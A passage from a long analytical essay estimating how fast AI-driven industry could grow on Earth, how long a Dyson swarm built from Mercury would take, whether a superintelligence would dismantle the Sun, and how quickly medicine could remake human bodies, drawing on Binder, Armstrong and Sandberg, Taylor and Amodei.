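In a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own table shows a significant effect. On the emergency schedule, making robots ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the doubling time rises from about eleven months to eighteen. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

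Other changes would speed growth up. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Old production methods could also become useful again, because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment for each tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robot workers were cheap. Binder combined several such changes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and his central estimate was a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing offices and similar overheads, and much less confident about the old methods, because few products have stayed the same since 1947.

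### How long would the switch take?

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so it would have to change first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change while keeping people's consumption at its current level. Binder uses energy output to measure the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and energy production is slow to expand.

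On the emergency schedule, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years if new plants start operating immediately, and after about four years with realistic construction delays. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. Repurposing the country's roughly $50 trillion worth of existing buildings and machines would save only a few months, because most are houses, shops and other things that people still use or that wouldn't help build factories.

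In Binder's model, the economy has 20 million robots after about four years. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Starting from that number, reaching 20 million in four years would take a doubling every six months. Binder compares his figures with Epoch AI's estimate that mature kinds of robots have doubled every 10 to 16 months. At those rates, the same increase would take six to ten years. But Epoch AI thinks companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, so the switch could start with many more robots. The first few years of the model are therefore ambitious but not absurd.

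Factory construction is slow too. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay between committing materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. In Binder's model, an average delay of six months for buildings reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a delay of a year reduces it to 0.60.

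Delays matter more when growth is faster. If equipment would grow at a rate *r* without delays, and each new machine needs a time *L* before it starts work, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r = 0.8 a year and a six-month construction delay, the growth rate g is 0.59 a year. If machines become ten times as productive, r rises to 8 but g rises only to 2.4, so the doubling time falls only fourfold, from 14 months to three and a half. To make industry double in weeks, a superintelligence would therefore have to shorten construction as well as improve the machines.

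### The energy payback bound

Binder's final set of calculations looks for limits that would hold even with better technology. Suppose a power system has an energy payback time T, and that its total power is P. Each new watt of capacity takes T watt-days of energy to build if T is in days. If the system spends all its power on expansion, it adds P/T of new capacity each day, so it grows at the rate 1/T. Any other use of the energy slows it down, so

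growth rate ≤ 1 / T

The shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 × T. This is a little less than the payback time because new panels help build more panels as soon as they are ready.

An automated economy needs energy for everything, so it can't sustain faster growth than its energy supply. Without offices and similar overheads, current technology would allow a growth rate of 1.15 a year, or a doubling every seven months. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity from ordinary solar panels lowers the rate to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. The power industry would then need almost 1.6 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, which alone limits growth to 0.64.

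Most of a solar panel's weight is there to make it last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, building panels to last 25 years wastes material, because the panels built today will soon be a tiny share of the total. Binder therefore designed a system that needs to work for only one year.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines roll it out over the ground, and steel staples hold it down. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that can capture sunlight in a layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, each square metre receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night. At 25% efficiency, with a further 20% loss to dust and heat, a square metre of panel delivers 40 watts. Making that square metre takes 4.1 megajoules, which it produces in 28 hours.

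Making the rest of the system takes much more energy than making the panels. Binder adds batteries that store energy by converting iron to rust and back, along with cables, voltage converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line. This brings the total energy payback time to 10.4 days: 6.6 for the electrical equipment, 2.0 for the batteries and 1.8 for the panels. If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy, the total would still be 3.4 days.

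### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days allows a doubling time of about a week, but this leaves out the energy used to build the factories. Today a smelter spreads that energy over decades of production. If industry doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have had little time to repay it. The faster the growth, the younger the factories, so the payback time itself rises with the growth rate:

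T = T₀ + Kg

Here T₀ is 10.4 days and K measures how much energy goes into the factories. Binder estimates K by going through 36 production steps. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, needs 16 days to turn out metal with as much embodied energy as the cell itself. The sum of all the steps gives K = 154 days². Since g can be at most 1/T, the fastest growth satisfies

Kg² + T₀g = 1

The solution is a growth rate of g = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building the factories raise the doubling time to 16 days.

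| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, electrical equipment and batteries | 35 | 7 days |
| Also the factories that make them | 20 | 13 days |
| Also processing and construction delays | 16 | 16 days |
| Today's heavier factories, without delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

The 16-day doubling time assumes that robots build most factories in two to three weeks each. That is far faster than anyone builds them now, but slower construction would lengthen the doubling time by a much smaller proportion. If every factory took 168 days, like Tesla's in Shanghai, the same equations would give a doubling time of about 32 days. If every factory took a year, it would be about seven weeks. A huge number of unfinished factories would then absorb much of the energy supply.

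Less efficient or shorter-lived perovskite panels would slow growth only a little. Nobody has yet produced these tandem cells commercially at scale, and the best laboratory versions convert about 28% of sunlight. But the panels account for only a sixth of the payback time, so if they were half as efficient as Binder assumes, they would add roughly two days to it. They also wouldn't have to last long while growth was fast. At a growth rate of 16 a year, replacing panels that failed after three months would take less than 2% of new production. One of the battery catalysts is also unproven, having worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, but a simpler catalyst would make the batteries only slightly less efficient. If no thin panel worked outdoors, however, the economy would have to use something like today's panels, and doublings would again take a year or more.

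A more serious limitation is that all these figures cover only energy. Binder calculates that if energy were free and everything else used current technology, the whole economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. The economy would still take five or six months to double, because machine tools and steel would then limit its growth. The solar design therefore removes one obstacle to doubling in weeks, but other industries would need equally drastic redesigns, which Binder hasn't worked out in the same detail.

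### Chips, robots and the last human jobs

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pressed him on chips. One argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to yearly doublings, because it is extremely complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry more. He also admitted that his tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry.

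His reply works for an economy that has already adjusted, but the objection is stronger for the first few years. A product can be a tiny share of spending and still delay all the production that depends on it if only one company knows how to make the machines that produce it. The number of chips needed is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that a server with eight advanced chips can replace about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If AI workers needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same $425,000 server would replace only one or two people.

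Robots are also still clumsy, but Binder argues that hardware isn't the main problem. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks. If a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to control it too. Factories could also redesign their products so that assembly takes less dexterity. This is a good answer if superintelligence already exists, though remote-controlled machines are often slower than hands. Slower robots make each task more expensive, but in Binder's table the doubling time is still only eighteen months when robots and computing both cost ten times as much.

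Some jobs might resist automation altogether. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This is the weak-link problem again. Binder answers that workers could move to the tasks machines can't do. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. His answer assumes that the workers can learn the remaining tasks, but even a large number of former office workers may not be much help if the missing skill is maintaining a particular chip-making machine.

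### Possible, but how likely?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026), who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but adds that they "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because the tables show how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work and owners reinvested the output. Whether anyone will automate all the work, and whether governments and owners will choose to expand so quickly, can't be read from the tables. Binder expects competition between countries to push them towards growth.

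Other economists agree about the conditional part. According to Trammell and Korinek, automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, while automating research might not be enough on its own. That makes robots more important to the forecast than the speed of invention. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious. It defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% a year, and argues that high confidence in it isn't justified, partly because the models have never been tested at such growth rates. Binder's slowest case in the table above, a doubling every 26 months, comes to about 38% a year, but he measures physical output instead of market value, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

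The same caution applies to input-output tables, which record what industries bought from each other when the economy was growing by a few per cent a year. Nobody has seen whether the same mix of inputs would work if every supplier had to double its output annually, with new staff, new mines and no spare parts in stock. A doubling time of one to two years seems the most defensible estimate for existing methods, and a doubling time of weeks would require machines that no one has built.

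### Materials, heat and land

Raw materials would limit industry's eventual size more than its early growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times as much GDP. This is correct for copper. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Thirty times that stock would be 24 billion tonnes, but estimates of all potentially recoverable copper are around five or six billion. If the stock doubled every year, the shortage would begin in about three years.

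Binder proposes using other materials. Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable with the same capacity as a copper one is thicker but weighs only half as much. Oil would run short even earlier, since building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of what is left. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate, so growth depends heavily on solar power.

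At about 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present power use, his solar design would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible. At around 500 terawatts, demand for nickel and tin would also exceed present reserves. These figures count the material in the system at one time. The panels last only a year, so industry would need the same amount again every year unless it recycled almost all of the material.

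Heat is a limit that is harder to avoid. Nuclear plants turn about a third of their heat into electricity, which also ends up as heat. A petawatt of nuclear electricity would add about six watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly one and a half times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. If the panels absorbed an extra tenth of the incoming sunlight compared with the ground they covered, a petawatt of solar electricity would add about one watt per square metre.

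Solar panels covering all the world's land would deliver about six petawatts, just over 300 times present power use. Reaching that limit would take between eight and nine doublings, which is less than nine years at one doubling a year, or about four and a half months at one every 16 days. Industry would be competing with farms, forests and cities for space long before then. Once it reached the limit, further growth on this scale would have to happen off Earth.

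## How long would a Dyson swarm take to build?

Industry that outgrew the Earth could keep growing by collecting sunlight in space. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a one-page paper about how to find aliens, the physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that a technological species expands until it runs short of matter or energy. He took the practical limits in a system like ours to be the mass of Jupiter and the total energy output of the Sun. At 1% growth a year, industry would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star.

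Dyson calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick. Aliens could live on such a layer and run their machines on the sunlight it absorbed. The layer would give off that energy as infrared radiation, so he proposed that astronomers search for dark objects that glow in the infrared.

Dyson wrote that he did not claim a Dyson sphere would be built in our solar system. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he described the sphere in a 2008 interview as no more than "a little joke".

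### Why a swarm and not a shell

Many readers took the "spherical shell" in Dyson's 1960 paper to mean a solid one. Dyson corrected them the same year, writing that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits (Wright 2020, *Dyson Spheres*).

A solid shell would have to hold itself up against the Sun's gravity, like a dome. The stress in it is GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, ρ is the density of the material and r is the shell's radius. The stress doesn't depend on the shell's thickness, so making it thicker wouldn't help. For iron at Earth's distance from the Sun, the stress is more than a thousand times what strong steel can bear.

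The shell also wouldn't stay in place. Wright explains that the Sun's pull on all the parts of a uniform shell adds up to zero, wherever the Sun is inside it. The pressure of sunlight cancels out in the same way. If something nudged the shell off centre, no force would bring it back, and it could drift until it hit the Sun.

The collectors in a swarm avoid both problems because they orbit the Sun as planets do. They also produce power as soon as they are in orbit, so the first ones can help supply the energy to build the rest.

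### Forty-four doublings

The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 21 trillion times as much. Our power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output, since 2^44 is about 18 trillion.

| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| 70 years (Dyson's 1% a year) | 3,100 years |
| 2 years | 88 years |
| 1 year | 44 years |
| 1 month | less than 4 years |
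| 16 days (Binder's fastest case for solar power on Earth) | less than 2 years |

The exact target makes little difference, because capturing 1% of the Sun's output instead of all of it saves fewer than seven doublings. Earth's land has room for only eight or nine of the 44 doublings. The other 36 or so have to happen in space, where economists' estimates of doubling times for industry on Earth may not apply.

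### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They found that launching the probes would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output, so they needed a way to collect that energy.

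*Eternity in six hours* proposes using Mercury for material because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. That is plenty for the large, light mirrors that would make up most of the swarm. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called dismantling planets the conservative assumption, because the daring one would be that materials become so good that nobody needs a planet.

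The plan makes five assumptions:

1. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
2. A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers. Processing and losses use up the rest.
3. Half the material is suitable for making collectors.
4. Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as useful energy.
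5. Turning material into collectors and moving them to the right orbits takes five years.

The new collectors power more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. On these assumptions, machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

Energy is scarce only at the beginning. Pulling Mercury apart completely against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. At the present rate, the world's energy supply would take about three billion years to provide that much, but the Sun emits it in 79 minutes. Even with the losses in the plan, 40 hours of the Sun's output would be enough.

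Using Jupiter would be much harder. Dyson estimated that rearranging it would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) calls this a bootstrap problem, because the builders would need the energy before they had the sphere to collect it. Its guess is that construction would take much longer than 1,000 years, compared with 100 to 1,000 years for cathedrals and the Great Wall of China. Starting with Mercury removes most of the energy problem. The comparison with cathedrals is also weak, because a partly built swarm could help power the rest of its own construction.

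### The five-year delay

The plan's figures allow a rough recalculation of how long a collector takes to generate the energy used to build it. Each square metre requires 7.8 kilograms of material from Mercury, half of which is unsuitable. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, and only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, so each square metre takes about 700 megajoules in total. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it delivers about 3,000 watts and so produces that much energy in 2.7 days.

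If energy were the only constraint, the swarm could double about every two days. The five-year delay stretches construction to decades. With the delay formula from the previous section, the doubling time is eight and a half months, and taking Mercury apart takes 36 years. This is close enough to Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years that we can use the formula to test how much each assumption matters.

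| Change to the plan | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| Delay of ten years | 15 months | 63 years |
| Delay of one year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| Delay of six months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| Collectors deliver a tenth of the energy | 13.5 months | 59 years |
| First solar array 1,000 times smaller | 8.5 months | 43 years |

The five-year figure also has the least support. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that it is much longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. Yet it has to account for all the mines, refineries, launchers and factories, which the plan doesn't count separately. In the first five years, the machines would lift about a million tonnes a year, as a medium-sized mine might. In the last four years, they would have to lift about 2.6 trillion tonnes every second, roughly 26 times what people now extract from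 the Earth in a year. The plan works only if the mining equipment multiplies as fast as the collectors.

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop works. This is true for their purpose, because six years and 63 years are both negligible in the history of a galaxy, but the difference matters a great deal for a forecast of this century. Epoch AI praises their paper as exploratory engineering, but similarly notes that such work can show that a plausible route exists without establishing when anyone will complete it.

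The most defensible doubling time for industry using existing methods on Earth is one to two years. If industry in space grew at that rate, the roughly 55 doublings from the first square kilometre to a complete swarm would take 55 to 110 years. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates about fifty years for a different design, with simple mirrors in orbit and most of the complicated machinery on or near Mars and the Earth. It projects that production would become mostly self-reliant after about a decade.

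### Getting rid of the heat

The plan's most serious omission may be that it sets no limit on waste heat. Near the end of the recalculated schedule, the collectors send almost 10^24 watts to Mercury. If 90% of that power became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 21,000 kelvin to radiate it away. That is more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun, and no machine on Mercury would survive it.

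Factories could do most of the processing in orbit, where there is room for large radiators, but the launchers have to be on the planet. Suppose they waste only 10% as much energy as they put into lifting, and that Mercury's whole surface can operate at 1,000 kelvin, which is too hot for most equipment. Radiating the waste heat from the surface would still take more than 1,300 years. The launchers could instead transfer the heat to their cargo, which would cool in space, but this would make each load roughly 800 degrees hotter when it left the planet.

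Lighter collectors are a better solution. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts. An iron film that thin weighs eight grams per square metre. If the finished collectors averaged 40 grams per square metre, the swarm would need only 1% of Mercury, and under the same assumptions the launchers could shed their heat in about 22 years. A forecast of a swarm within decades is therefore much easier to defend if the builders don't have to dismantle all of Mercury.

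### Moving and steering the collectors

Material from Mercury starts out in the plane of Mercury's orbit, but a complete swarm needs orbits tilted at every angle. Because Mercury orbits at 48 kilometres a second, launching a load directly into an orbit over the Sun's poles would take about 250 times as much energy as lifting it off the planet. The five assumptions don't include this energy.

The collectors could instead use the pressure of sunlight, like a sail. Reaching a polar orbit this way would take about six centuries for collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, but only about six years at 40 grams. The builders could also leave the polar orbits empty. Orbits tilted by up to 30 degrees can catch half the Sun's light, which is one doubling short of all of it.

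Once the collectors are in place, they have to avoid each other. Armstrong and Sandberg say this takes careful coordination but is not a major difficulty. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculates how soon collisions would begin if the coordination failed. In a swarm with random orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. A more exact version of the formula gives about two months for a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and two weeks at Mercury's.

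The first collisions would cause many more, because each would throw out fragments fast enough to shatter other collectors. Lacki estimates that such a cascade could grind down a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that an unattended swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

Builders would arrange the collectors' orbits rather than leave them random, but Lacki finds that this doesn't delay collisions if the orbits drift enough to cross. The collectors therefore need constant steering, and even a short failure of the control system could destroy decades of work. The danger grows as construction advances, because a swarm that covers 1% of the sky has about a hundred times longer to recover from a failure than one that covers all of it.

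### Can factories in space copy themselves?

Every schedule in this section assumes that machines can make all their own replacements from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg mention two self-replicating designs from 1980, a lunar factory by NASA and a probe by Robert Freitas. The probe's 500-tonne replicator would have needed 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it collected its fusion fuel slowly. At that speed, 44 doublings would take 22,000 years.

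*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory with a power station, workshops, its own transport system, and a plant that makes metals, plastic and propellant. Astronauts would supervise it closely because a fully robotic version is, according to the paper, beyond current technology. The paper suggests that only a civilisation that already has a Dyson sphere might be able to build the robotic version. If so, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could never start, since it needs robotic factories to build the sphere.

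Superintelligence would probably remove the need for astronauts, whose job is to notice problems and decide what to do about them. But it would not automatically supply materials that Mercury lacks. The planet is mostly iron and silicate rock, and factories there would have to run without the air and flowing water that industry on Earth uses for cooling and chemical processing.

The space factories could import very little from Earth. The collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weigh 1.65 × 10^23 kilograms in total. If only a billionth of that had to come from Earth, perhaps as chips or special lubricants, the imports would weigh 165 billion tonnes. All the world's rockets lift a few thousand tonnes a year, and only into orbit around the Earth. Even with collectors a hundred times lighter, the imports would weigh 1.65 billion tonnes. The factories would therefore need their own chip plants,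 or designs that use advanced chips in very few places.

The starting equipment is a smaller obstacle. A square kilometre of panels on Mercury would produce about three gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. Sending that much hardware would be very expensive, but starting with a thousandth of it would delay the project by only about seven years if the smaller factory could still make every part it needed.

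### What is in orbit in 2026

Nobody has built even a small version of such a factory, and very little power is available in space. The International Space Station's solar panels produce roughly 200 kilowatts. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, has around ten thousand satellites. If each produced 20 kilowatts, the network would generate 0.2 gigawatts, one-fifteenth of the output of the first array in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Growing from there to the Sun's full output would take about 61 doublings instead of 44, though factories on Earth could supply the first few quickly.

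Other projects are still experiments or proposals:

- **Solar power for use on Earth.** In 2023, a team from the California Institute of Technology beamed a barely detectable amount of power from a satellite to the ground. No commercial plant exists.
- **Data centres.** The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, but an application is not a firm construction plan.
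- **Manufacturing.** In 2024, a capsule from Varda Space Industries returned to Earth with crystals of an HIV drug that it had grown in orbit, from ingredients that came from Earth.

All this equipment came from factories on Earth. The most relevant experiment for a Dyson swarm is probably a much smaller one, in which a NASA device on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air between 2021 and 2023. Nobody has yet smelted metal on another world.

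Mercury is particularly hard to reach. No spacecraft has made a soft landing there. The European and Japanese mission BepiColombo left Earth in October 2018 and is due to enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026. More powerful rockets could get there faster, but a project that relied on spare parts from Earth would still progress slowly.

Because of these gaps, the first doublings in space would depend on machines nobody has tested, so a forecaster should allow years for getting the first factory to work before counting any doublings. The gaps don't show that a swarm is impossible, and a superintelligence that controlled a large industry on Earth could close some of them quickly.

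### Why a superintelligence might want the Sun itself

A Dyson swarm collects sunlight and leaves the Sun intact. In *On Eating the Sun* (2025), Jessica Taylor argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would go further and turn at least half of the Sun's mass into computers and other machines.

Taylor's argument relies on work by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. That limit is proportional to the computer's total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Memory has a similar limit. By this measure, sunlight carries very little of the Sun's potential for computing, because the Sun turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its whole life. The Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

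Taylor describes two ways this could happen. A single authority would want more computing power to discover technology sooner, and could later turn the machines into something else. If several powers competed, whoever had more machines would have an advantage. Taylor expects the Sun to be mostly gone within 10,000 years and calls this estimate conservative.

Readers of *On Eating the Sun* objected mainly to the speed. One estimated that the energy needed to take the Sun apart equals around 20 million years of its output. Heat inside the Sun could supply about half of that. Supplying the other half within 10,000 years would take about a thousand times the Sun's power.

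Other readers suggested fusion. Fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 kilograms off the Sun's surface, so fuel would not be the problem. One reader imagined fusion reactors that weigh 1,000 tonnes and produce 100 gigawatts each. Matching the Sun's output with these reactors would take about 1% of Mercury's mass, far more than the reader estimated. Producing a thousand times the Sun's output would take nearly two-thirds of the Earth's mass. If a tenth of that output became waste heat, the solar system would have to shed heat at 100 times the Sun's output.

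Another reader wrote that the essay relied mainly on its claim about speed, which Taylor had barely argued for. Taylor agreed that the arguments could be better and might require more physics, and compared the difficulty to predicting how Garry Kasparov would beat you at chess. The comparison is only partly convincing, because we know that a chess game can be won in an afternoon but not whether a star can be dismantled in 10,000 years. *On Eating the Sun* gives a good reason why a superintelligence might want the Sun's matter, but very little evidence about how soon it could get it.

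Some replies to *On Eating the Sun* question whether anyone would need to hurry. One later comment suggests removing two-thirds of the Sun's mass and using mirrors to keep the Earth bright. The remaining star would be a red dwarf that could burn for trillions of years. Another reader thinks most people would refuse to let anyone dismantle the Sun, and proposes a swarm too thin to notice from Earth, along with probes that dismantle neighbouring stars. This reader guesses that leaving the Sun intact would delay expansion by a few years at most. In the meantime, a thin swarm that caught only 1% of the Sun's light would still provide about 200 billion times as much power as people use today.

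## How quickly could human bodies be remade?

Remaking every human body would take very little material compared with building a Dyson swarm. All living people together weigh about 450 million tonnes, roughly a ninth of the cement the world makes in a year. The slow steps are learning how to change a living body and checking that the change is safe.

The table lists four kinds of body modification, roughly from easiest to hardest. The middle column lists what people or nature have already done, and the right-hand column lists what no known law of physics forbids but nobody has shown to be achievable.

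| Goal | Already shown | Not known to be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Cure disease | Vaccines wiped out smallpox. Gene therapy relieves most treated patients of sickle cell pain crises. | Preventing or curing nearly every disease |
| Halt ageing | Drugs and gene changes lengthen the lives of mice and worms. Some tortoises live more than 150 years. | Stopping or reversing ageing throughout a human body |
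| Redesign adult form and senses | Implants let deaf people hear. Salamanders regrow lost legs. | Giving an adult a chosen shape or an entirely new organ |
| Replace the body or emulate the brain | Artificial hearts keep patients alive for months. Researchers have mapped a fruit fly's brain. | Running a particular person's mind on a computer |

The examples from nature are weaker evidence than they look. Tortoises show that vertebrate tissues can last 150 years, but their bodies developed that way from the egg. Giving an adult human the same durability would mean changing an existing body of tens of trillions of cells.

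Curing diseases would also extend life much less than halting ageing would. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so cures that halved the death rate at every age would add only about eight years of life. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 through cures alone would take almost nine such halvings, which would leave death rates at less than 1/400 of today's.

### A century of biology in ten years

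Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the best-known forecast for medicine. Amodei, who did research in biology and neuroscience before he worked on AI, imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person, and directs laboratory robots and human staff. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicts it would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

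He names five factors that limit what extra intelligence can do:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
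- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation that erases information uses some energy.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits eventually, for example by inventing cell cultures that can replace animal experiments, and he treats only physical laws as absolute.

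His estimate of a tenfold acceleration depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Because most such discoveries don't depend on each other, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

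CRISPR supports this argument only in part. Researchers worked out what it was for by comparing its sequences with those of viruses, and for years they had few genomes to compare. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked data as well as ideas. *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay from Asimov Press, makes the related point that biology first needs faster experiments and better datasets.

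Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments and instruments would have to work the first time. By the speed-up formula from earlier, even if everything except waiting became instantaneous, research could become ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time it takes now.

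His list includes reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, and at least 95% less cancer. People would also control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom". The cancer figure is more optimistic than the trend he cites for it. If cancer deaths keep falling by 2% a year, they will be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

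Amodei also predicts that lifespans will double to about 150 years. His main evidence is that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and the maximum lifespan hardly changed. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest confirmed human life. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would need different methods but says he is relying on the long trend anyway. His animal evidence is more relevant. He says that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter on the Weizmann Institute's website, gives a figure of up to 50% for mice but adds that achieving this in humans seems difficult.

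Amodei has not withdrawn or lengthened the forecast since 2024. At Davos in January 2025 he repeated that AI might double human lifespans in five to ten years (Lifeboat Foundation, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, 2025). *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, uses almost the same definition of powerful AI and again warns that the physical world might slow it down. But his estimate of when such AI will arrive has changed. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, and in the later essay he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He has since called for slower AI development, which would delay its arrival without changing the five to ten years that follow.

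### Is the forecast too tame?

Many readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei was underestimating AI. One of them wrote a post whose title states its central claim, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. In a reply to a commenter, the author argued that the achievements in Amodei's essay are not what a superintelligence would produce. The author expects vast differences in intelligence to produce results that look like magic, extremely quickly, by getting around obstacles that seem fundamental to people. As evidence that there is room above the human level, the author notes that people differ a lot in ability, that brains run on very limited hardware, and that scientists still haven't worked out important details of how common illnesses spread.

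An earlier LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, contains the more specific criticism that AI would keep improving after it reached the level of a Nobel Prize winner, so over the next ten years it should become far smarter, faster and more numerous than the system Amodei describes. Amodei answers in a footnote that he expects AI to keep improving, but thinks the gains will matter less and less because other factors will limit progress. One critic replied that nobody can be confident these limits are unavoidable, because AI would put more thought into each one than civilisation has put into any topic so far. Another suggested that human-like robots alone could make experiments ten times faster.

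In the replies, several readers defended Amodei. One objected to the post's title because Bostrom and most other writers define superintelligence by what a mind can do, and a country of geniuses fits that definition. By that definition, Amodei believes in superintelligence but disagrees about its effects. The correction is fair, and the remaining disagreement is about the potency assumption.

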